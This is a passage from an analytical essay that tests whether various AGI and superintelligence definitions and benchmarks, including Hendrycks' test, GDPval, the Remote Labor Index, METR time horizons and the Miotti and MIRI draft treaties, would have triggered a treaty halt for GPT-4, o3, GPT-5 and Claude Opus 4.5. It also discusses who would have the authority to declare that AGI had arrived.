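When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. If p keeps falling, M(p) approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. A system with the same score in every ability gets that score at every p, while an uneven system scores lower as p falls.

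| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati reports these values. He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. He regards even 24% as optimistic, because the score for each ability is itself an average that hides zeros. GPT-5's 60% for hearing, for example, combines full marks for recognizing speech with none for rhythm. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

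His measure would make an unstable trigger, though he is right that an average can hide a serious gap. He simulated a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on memory storage and was otherwise unchanged, and found that its score on his measure rose substantially. With the scores in the table of abilities, it would rise from 24% to about 54%, while the ordinary average would rise by three points. If the threshold were 50%, one moderately successful memory feature could be enough to cross it, and inspectors might have no warning from the previous model's score.

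The result also depends on which tests go into the formula. Fourati applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 67%. None of them tested whether a model could retain new information from one day to the next. He warns that a total reflects only the abilities tested, so a treaty would have to list the tests along with the formula.

Setting a minimum for every ability is a simpler way to stop strengths from offsetting weaknesses, because nobody needs to calculate a mean. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that a system reaches only if it passes a threshold in every family of tasks, and it counts the system's worst result within each family. Under such a rule, GPT-5 would fail any threshold above zero because of its memory score.

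### Bars of 50%, 80% and 100%

Suppose the treaty uses the arithmetic mean and sets the threshold at 50%. GPT-4 scores well below that, and GPT-5 scores above it. The trigger would have fired in October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's score, about two months after OpenAI released the model.

The margin is small, though, and it comes from abilities that have little to do with why anyone wants a halt. GPT-5 earned 6 points for recognizing speech and speaking, and 2 for generating images and videos. If a developer removed both sets of features, the model would score 49% and remain legal, with the same knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Removing speech alone would still leave it over the threshold, at 51%.

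At a threshold of 80%, neither model would set off the trigger. Full marks in memory storage, vision and working memory would raise GPT-5 only to 79%. However, a system with full marks in eight abilities and zeros in the other two would reach 80%, even if it could neither see nor remember anything from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability beside the total.

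If the threshold is 100%, neither model triggers the treaty either, and the choice of mean no longer matters. No ability can score above 100%, so every mean in Fourati's family equals 100% only if all ten scores do. The disadvantage is that any gap, however trivial, keeps a system legal. A system that outperformed every scientist alive but could not keep a musical beat would score 99%, because that ability is worth one point. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of their paper.

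A government that opposed a halt at 50% could argue that the treaty misused its own source, in which only 100% signifies AGI. This argument would be weak if the treaty stated the number, because the parties would have chosen to stop before AGI arrived. Reading the treaty in light of its purpose would probably support them, since a halt that begins only once AGI exists may be too late to prevent what they feared.

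### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Their "Levels of AGI" framework rates systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions: performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The framework considers only what a system can do, and it does not require physical abilities. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels, above a level 0 for systems without AI:

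| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of a table in which Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini at "Emerging AGI". If a treaty banned "AGI as defined in the Levels framework" without naming a level, a government could argue that Emerging AGI is a kind of AGI and that the ban had applied since 2023. Its opponents would reply that an emerging AGI is not yet AGI. Both readings are reasonable, and the drafters could prevent the dispute by naming a level.

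If the treaty set the threshold at "Emerging", GPT-4 and every later system in the retroactive test would set off the trigger, since nobody has suggested that o3 or its successors are worse than an unskilled adult at most tasks. If the threshold were "Competent", GPT-4 would not set it off. The models of 2025 are harder to rate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* appeared in the same month as o3 and still treats Competent AGI as unachieved, but it assesses systems from around 2024.

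"Skilled adults" is a better comparison than "human-level", because a translation would presumably have to match the work of people who can translate. But the framework does not supply an agreed list of tasks, and "most" tasks has no meaning without one. o3 might well pass if the list consisted of written questions and short programs, and fail if it included month-long projects.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They object that the framework treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and they propose five levels of generality as well. This would describe systems more accurately, but negotiators would have to agree on a second level before they had a trigger.

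### DeepMind's framework of 2026

Morris also co-wrote DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It would give every system a profile across ten faculties and no overall score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

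Burnell and colleagues would measure a system in three steps. Examiners first give it a wide range of tasks that developers have not seen, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results. A large group of people, representative of all adults who have completed secondary school, then does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of the group that the system outperforms in each faculty.

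The main advance is the comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' test, for lacking robust human comparisons. A treaty could then require a system to score above the human median in all ten faculties. That wording would settle which people the system is compared with and whether strengths in some faculties can offset weaknesses in others.

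Most people would fail to meet that bar, which requires scoring above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The true share would be larger, because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, but it would still be far below half.

No published result lets anyone apply this bar to the four systems in the retroactive test. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems and say that there are still no good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. For the older test, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, although developers had released several more capable models by then.

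### Whether human abilities are the right ones for machines

Both frameworks take their categories from research on people, and those categories may not suit machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, explains that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many of them someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single underlying factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores, which is why an hour of testing can reveal so much about a person.

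Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. He gives two possible explanations other than models having more general intelligence than people. Later models are better than earlier ones at everything, which makes all the scores rise together, and models learn from much of the same text. When he compared only models from the same period, the share of variation explained by one factor on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models appeared. The later figure comes from just four models, so it is only weak evidence that models' abilities are becoming less correlated.

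GPT-5's profile is better evidence for the objection, because it combines perfect mathematics with no ability to form new memories, and no healthy person has that combination. When abilities can be this uneven, an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. It is also uncertain whether a model's abilities divide into these ten.

Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as taking in text directly without seeing it. They reply that the categories describe what a system can accomplish, whatever happens inside it. A system that is clearly worse than people in one of the ten faculties does not match the generality of human intelligence. They add that researchers still need to establish what such a weakness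 means for real work.

This reply is good enough for a treaty that defines AGI by comparison with humans, because such a treaty can use the ten abilities as a checklist without a correct theory of how machines think. But the reply doesn't justify giving each ability a weight of 10%, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues, for example, treat speed separately from the ten faculties. Without speed, GPT-5's average would rise from 57% to 60%. If a treaty counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, GPT-5 would score 90% and GPT-4 45%, so a trigger set at 80% would fire on GPT-5.

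### The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

A treaty could also do without a total and list several tests that one system must pass. Forecasters have used such a list for years. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the prediction site Metaculus when a single system would be able to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that can pass as human
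- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too large"
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

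The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. It also requires the system to be "unified", which is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. According to the passage quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes, a unified system could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during a game.

Different systems had probably met most of the list between them by 2025. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Mollick thought only the Atari game remained, since GPT-3 had passed the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT. This account is second-hand and seems to confuse a score of 75% with the 75th percentile, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 met the SAT requirement.

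The Turing test requirement is also open to dispute. GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time in the March 2025 study. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four requirements, because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail. Whether the study counts therefore depends on how hard its judges tried to make GPT-4.5 fail.

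The question was still open in October 2025, when the forecasters' estimate was 17 October 2027. Three different models had achieved the successes, but the question requires a single model to achieve them all. The main obstacle would have been the 1984 video game, since nobody had shown that any of these models could also learn it under the stated conditions. None of the four systems would therefore have triggered a treaty clause based on this list.

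Under a treaty, nobody who wanted AI development to continue would have a reason to attempt the game. The list could also produce the opposite error, because a developer could perhaps satisfy the clause by training one language model on exactly these four tasks, without making it much more general than the models already on sale.

The question's title has also changed. An older copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lacks the word "weakly". A treaty drafted in 2020 might have used the list as its definition of AGI, and by 2025 its opponents could have pointed out that even the forecasters no longer called it that.

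### The verdicts

The retroactive test counts only results that somebody had published by the end of 2025.

| Wording | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 50% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test | Does not fire (27%) | Does not fire (no score) | Fires (57%) | Does not fire (no score) |
| Average of at least 80% | Does not fire | Does not fire (no score) | Does not fire | Does not fire (no score) |
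| Average of 100% | Does not fire | Does not fire (no score) | Does not fire | Does not fire (no score) |
| Coherence-based measure of at least 50% | Does not fire (7%) | Does not fire (no score) | Does not fire (24%) | Does not fire (no score) |
| "Emerging" in the Levels framework | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Competent" in the Levels framework | Does not fire | Cannot be decided from the text | Cannot be decided from the text | Cannot be decided from the text |
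| Above the human median in all ten DeepMind faculties | Does not fire (no results) | Does not fire (no results) | Does not fire (no results) | Does not fire (no results) |
| All four Metaculus requirements | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 escape the 50% bar only because Hendrycks and colleagues did not score them. Claude Opus 4.5 came out three months after GPT-5, and an examiner might have put it on either side of the line, depending partly on how well it handled sound and images. A treaty that relied on whatever scores researchers happened to publish would reward developers for keeping their models away from examiners. To prevent this, it would have to oblige them to submit every new model for testing.

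## Wordings that ask for autonomous economic work or superiority over humans

A model that scores well on tests may still do a job poorly. OpenAI instead defines AGI by paid work, which a system must do better than people. Definitions of superintelligence go further, requiring a system to outperform people at most things or at everything. None of the four systems in the retroactive test clearly met any of these standards, though on one measure a different model from December 2025 already beat professionals at most tasks. One draft treaty largely avoids the question of whether a system meets such a standard, because it bans large training runs before superintelligence appears.

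### The definition in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI relies on the term when it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. The Charter doesn't explain "autonomous", "outperform" or "most", so if a treaty copied the definition, whoever applied it would have to decide what all three mean.

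A freelancer who receives a brief and delivers the finished work a week later is autonomous, and a business owner, who also decides which work is worth doing, is more so. The freelancer's kind of autonomy fits the definition better, since most workers pursue goals that an employer or client has set. But the word "highly" must add something, and it seems at least to exclude a system whose every answer a person has to check.

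A system that only matches humans does not "outperform" them. The definition leaves open whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, and whether speed and cost count as well as quality. Counting cost could change the result, since a translator who is slightly worse than her colleague but charges a hundredth of the price may well win most of the contracts.

"Most" could refer to tasks, occupations, hours or wages. Suppose there are 44 occupations of equal size, and a system beats people at 60% of the tasks in 24 of them and at 10% of the tasks in the other 20. It is then ahead in a majority of occupations but beats people at only 37% of all tasks.

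Ordinary usage also counts plumbing, nursing and farming as economically valuable work. If the definition covers them, a large share of all work is beyond a language model without a robot. A government that wanted to avoid a halt would insist on this reading. But if the treaty's purpose is to prevent a loss of control, a purposive reading favours leaving physical work out, because a system that could do most office work, including AI research, would be worrying long before it could do manual jobs.

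The plural "systems" is another problem, because fifty specialized programs might together outperform people at most work, though few people would call any of them general. The mix of valuable work also changes over time. When machines do a job cheaply, people pay less for it, so the work machines do badly becomes a larger share of all valuable work. A drafter could keep this shift from affecting the trigger by fixing the list of occupations and their weights when the parties sign.

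OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". This wording does not require autonomy or economic work, and it is too vague to apply to any of the four systems. Altman published new principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A treaty should therefore include the full wording of its definition rather than refer to "AGI as OpenAI defines it".

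### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

OpenAI has since built a test, *GDPval*, that measures something close to its own definition. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and chose 44 occupations within them that earn high total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

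Other professionals in the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with a human's, without being told which is which. They did this for 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 35.2% for its o3 and 39.0% for its GPT-5.

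Later models did much better. In Brand and Burnham's (2026) report for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, GPT-5.2 Pro ranked first as of February 2026, beating the professional on 60% of tasks and tying on another 14%. OpenAI had released this model in December 2025, so if it had been one of the four systems, it would have triggered a clause that required a win rate above 50% on GDPval. The standard GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied on 21%, so whether it triggered the clause would have depended on rounding, unless ties counted.

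GDPval is stricter than the Charter in one respect, because its professionals have more experience than most workers. A model that usually loses to them might still beat an ordinary employee. GDPval is more lenient in other respects, because it leaves out manual work, conversations with other people, and tasks that depend on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge. Its instructions also contain everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context for itself. A high GDPval score is therefore weak evidence that a system is "highly autonomous".

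Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time professionals would save by letting GPT-5 try each task first. A professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, so it is 90 times as fast. But with a win rate of 39%, the professional still has to do 61% of the tasks. The expected time per task is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

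which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, the same procedure takes longer than working alone. If speed counts towards "outperform", the figure of 90 is relevant only for a system that nobody has to check.

The scores are also noisy. Two professionals agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time, so a treaty body would need many judges before it could act on a score of 51%. A win rate also counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work as acceptable but weaker than the human's, but about 3% of the failures would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. An employer might prefer a slightly worse worker who never makes such mistakes.

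### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whole projects instead. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought finished work from freelancers, along with the brief and files for each job. One project was to turn photographs of a pair of earbuds into a 3D model and five product animations. Most of the 240 projects came from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects cost an average of $633 and took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

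An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Three evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5's was 1.7%. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had requested. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored about 4%, according to Brand and Burnham.

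Scores rose quickly in 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest rate so far, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports 16.1% for the same July update. By either figure, Fable 5 failed more than four projects in five. Part of the rise probably comes from a better setup. The first agents had one hour per project and little professional software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized their drafts.

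### Why the two measures disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A government that wanted a halt would cite GDPval, and its opponents would cite the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly real projects that freelancers had completed |
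| Typical work | Research, writing and office documents | 3D models, video, design and audio |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later best result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

The gap is probably due mainly to the kind of work each measure tests. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which favoured multimedia, and Brand and Burnham describe work with images and sound as a general weakness of current models. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, at which language models are strongest. The scoring rule doesn't explain the gap, because both figures count ties as successes.

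Task length may be a second reason, but the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did not succeed less often on jobs that take humans longer. The models failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

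The agents' tools explain some of the gap too. The first tests on the Remote Labor Index probably understated what the models could do, and common design programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers that some agents used. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the researchers had improved the set-up, so better tools left most of the gap in place.

Neither measure is a fair sample of "economically valuable work". If multimedia makes up a small part of the economy, a system could fail at nearly all multimedia projects and still outperform people at most work. Winning most of GDPval's tasks, meanwhile, would not mean that a system could hold any of the 44 jobs. Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these tests would not show that AI could take over whole professions, because real work involves questions, feedback and much context that the tests leave out. They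 expect models that score this well to change how people work, with more delegating and checking, as coding tools have for programmers.

A treaty body that used either measure would also have to pay human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a trigger depends on the score itself, so this error could have started a halt by mistake.

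### How long a model can work alone

A third measure is more directly about autonomy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

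A model that fails half its attempts is hardly autonomous, since somebody has to find out which ones failed. METR therefore also uses a horizon at 80% success, which is shorter because models succeed more often on shorter tasks. A treaty would do better to use the 80% horizon. If "highly autonomous" meant a week's work without help, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen short at either success rate. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, more than seven times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 even at 50%.

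The time-horizon method suits coding, where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The Center for AI Safety's results suggest that it would not suit freelance work in general. A treaty that defined autonomy by a time horizon would therefore have to specify the kind of task as well as its length and the required success rate.

### Miotti's superintelligence and Cowen's o3

Some definitions of superintelligence do not set a much higher bar than AGI, although the term suggests one. Miotti's draft treaty defines it as AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains". Exceeding human level in most domains is enough to meet this definition, so the words "or all" do not raise the bar.

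Cowen's description of o3, which was on sale in 2025, came close to this definition. He called o3 AGI and claimed that it beat humans "pretty much across the board". Taken literally, that claim describes more than AGI, because a system that beats humans across the board also beats them in most domains. Kazemi had claimed earlier that OpenAI's models were better than most humans at most tasks. If "human-level" means the level of a typical person, that is also close to a claim of superintelligence.

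The evidence does not support Cowen's description. Miotti lists five domains that the definition might include: general problem-solving, social skills, planning and strategic thinking, scientific research, and AI development. On ARC-AGI-2, a fair test of problem-solving, o3 did far worse than members of the public. Cowen offered no evidence about the other four domains, unless his question about trade policy counts as strategic thinking. GDPval is also evidence against his description, because o3's win rate was well below half even in work done on a computer.

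A supporter of a halt could answer that Miotti's list is only illustrative, because he wrote "potentially including". The draft does not define a domain. If every university subject counts as a domain and the standard is a typical adult, o3 probably exceeded human level in most domains, since few adults know much about organic chemistry or Roman law. If the standard is the people who normally work in each domain, o3 fell short. The same ambiguity makes Miotti's AGI clause hard to apply, but here o3 remains legal under the middle reading.

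The distinction has no practical effect in Miotti's draft, because Article II(4) bans both AGI and superintelligence. It would matter in a treaty that regulated AGI and banned only superintelligence, where the word "most" could bring the ban forward by years.

### "All cognitive tasks"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a far higher bar. The introduction to its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system does not meet this bar if people do as well as it does at even one ordinary task. GPT-5 therefore falls short because it lacks long-term memory, and o3 does because of its results on ARC-AGI-2.

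The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition and uses a similar description: AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "Essentially" allows trivial exceptions, such as keeping a musical beat. But "all humans" requires the system to beat the best person in every field, while MIRI's "humans" might mean people in general. None of the four systems meets this description either.

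Article II of MIRI's treaty text, which is in an appendix, instead defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based on danger rather than generality, so a system qualifies only if it could carry out such a plan, regardless of whether it can draw, sing or beat everyone at every exam.

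This definition would be nearly useless as the condition for a halt. Nobody had evidence that any of the four systems met it, but nobody could have tested it fully either. A successful demonstration would also leave no one to declare a halt. MIRI's draft can use the definition only because very little in it depends on proving that a system meets the definition.

### Why MIRI's draft does not wait for superintelligence

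Article I of MIRI's draft forbids the parties to build superintelligence or to carry out activities that "materially advance toward" it. In an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the article itself gives the reason, which is that nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence. MIRI's researchers want a treaty that also prevents accidents, and they contrast this with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans the use and transfer of such weapons but does not stop anyone from testing one or building one by accident.

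They would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before its developer trains it. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they have to control the computers that could run it as well as those that could train another, which requires more intrusive inspections.

The draft therefore bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that was well below the frontier from the start. MIRI's researchers estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. As a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They also cite the 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union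 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that governments can measure a number like that and so avoid disputes about what a word means.

Two further provisions make the limit easier to enforce. The draft counts operations in their original format or converted to 16-bit operations, whichever total is higher, which closes the loophole in Miotti's definition of FLOP. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to show how much computation a developer used, not what the model would have become.

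In the retroactive test, this draft restricts GPT-4 less than Miotti's does. OpenAI had a working version before January 2023, so the draft would treat GPT-4 as an existing model. People could keep using it, and OpenAI could train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's compute clause also bans possession and use. The developers of the three later systems would almost certainly have broken MIRI's limit.

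A compute limit alone would not restrain AI capabilities for long. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, less than three years after GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit. The draft therefore also bans some research, but the ban is vaguely worded. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it covers training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" and "toward", much as they would have to interpret "human-level" in Miotti's draft.

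One objection to the limit is that it bans many harmless models. MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, though it allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They reply that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. Whether that justifies giving up those benefits depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. If one accepts their estimate of the danger, a limit that is certain to apply in time is better than a more accurate definition of superintelligence that applies too late.

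### The verdicts

| Wording | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, physical work included | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| OpenAI's Charter, work on a computer only | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | Cannot be decided from the text |
| Miotti: above human level in "most" domains | Does not fire, unless "human-level" means a typical adult | Does not fire, with the same exception | Does not fire, with the same exception | Does not fire, with the same exception |
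| MIRI's introduction: "all cognitive tasks" | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| MIRI's treaty text: could destroy humanity | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Does not fire, unless later training exceeded 10^23 FLOP | Almost certainly fires | Almost certainly fires | Almost certainly fires |

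Claude Opus 4.5 is the hard case under the Charter. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had already matched or beaten professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, so Opus 4.5 may well have been ahead on most of them. But it failed about 96% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the Charter gives no reason to prefer one measure to the other. A government that opposed a halt would still have the better argument, because GDPval gives a model complete instructions and a single task, and success under those conditions does not make a system "highly autonomous". If physical work counts too, the model would have had to outperform humans at almost all computer work to make up for the physical work it could not do.

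## Who would have had to decide that AGI had arrived

A halt trigger takes effect only when someone with the authority to apply it finds that a system meets its condition. Microsoft's researchers lacked that authority when they called GPT-4 an early AGI in March 2023, as did Cowen when he called o3 AGI in April 2025. A treaty would have needed a rule about who decides, and under most such rules neither claim would have led to a halt by the end of 2025. A court might have ordered a halt, but probably not by then.

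To see what difference it makes who decides, suppose the treaty used Miotti's definition of AGI, which GPT-4 probably meets on a literal reading. Miotti's draft leaves each government to decide for itself whether a system meets the definition. The table gives four other rules for who decides, each with an invented clause.

| Rule | Invented clause | "Sparks" claim, 2023 | o3 claim, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
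| Developer's declaration | "The halt begins when a developer declares that its system is AGI." | No halt | No halt |
| Court | "Any Party may ask the Court to rule that a system is AGI." | Possible, but probably after 2025 | Possible, but later still |
| Expert panel | "Fifteen experts shall decide by a simple majority." | Halt unlikely | Halt unlikely |
| Scientific consensus | "The halt begins when experts generally agree that AGI exists." | No halt | No halt |

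### OpenAI's power to declare AGI

The contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft come closest to a real rule that leaves the decision to the developer. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" (announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft would have no commercial rights to an AGI, so a great deal of money depended on what counted as one.

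The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is the Charter's definition with "system" in the singular, which seems to rule out a collection of specialized programs.

OpenAI gave the six-member board of its non-profit parent the power to determine when the company had "attained AGI", VentureBeat reported. Fortune (2025) described this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model.

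A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes a summary of a report on the test by The Information, a technology news site that saw documents OpenAI had given to investors. Profits are easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they don't measure general intelligence. A narrow program that designed best-selling drugs might pass, and a generally intelligent system might fail if its developer gave it away. Because the test reportedly required the ability to generate profits, somebody would also have had to forecast them.

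Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI would declare AGI early or late. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article from October 2025, argues that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it, expected OpenAI to delay. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after which most of its members left. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen the replacements, and that the new board would have "every reason to delay". It compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always a day away. OpenAI had still made no declaration by October 2025, but that doesn't show who was right, since the board may have thought that its models fell short.

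Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from a partner's claims under the contract, but under a halt treaty it would stop OpenAI's own research. The developer with the best model might still want a halt if the treaty banned only the training of more capable systems, because it could keep selling its model while the treaty prevented its rivals from catching up. Miotti's draft removes this advantage by banning use as well, but then hardly any developer would have a reason to declare AGI.

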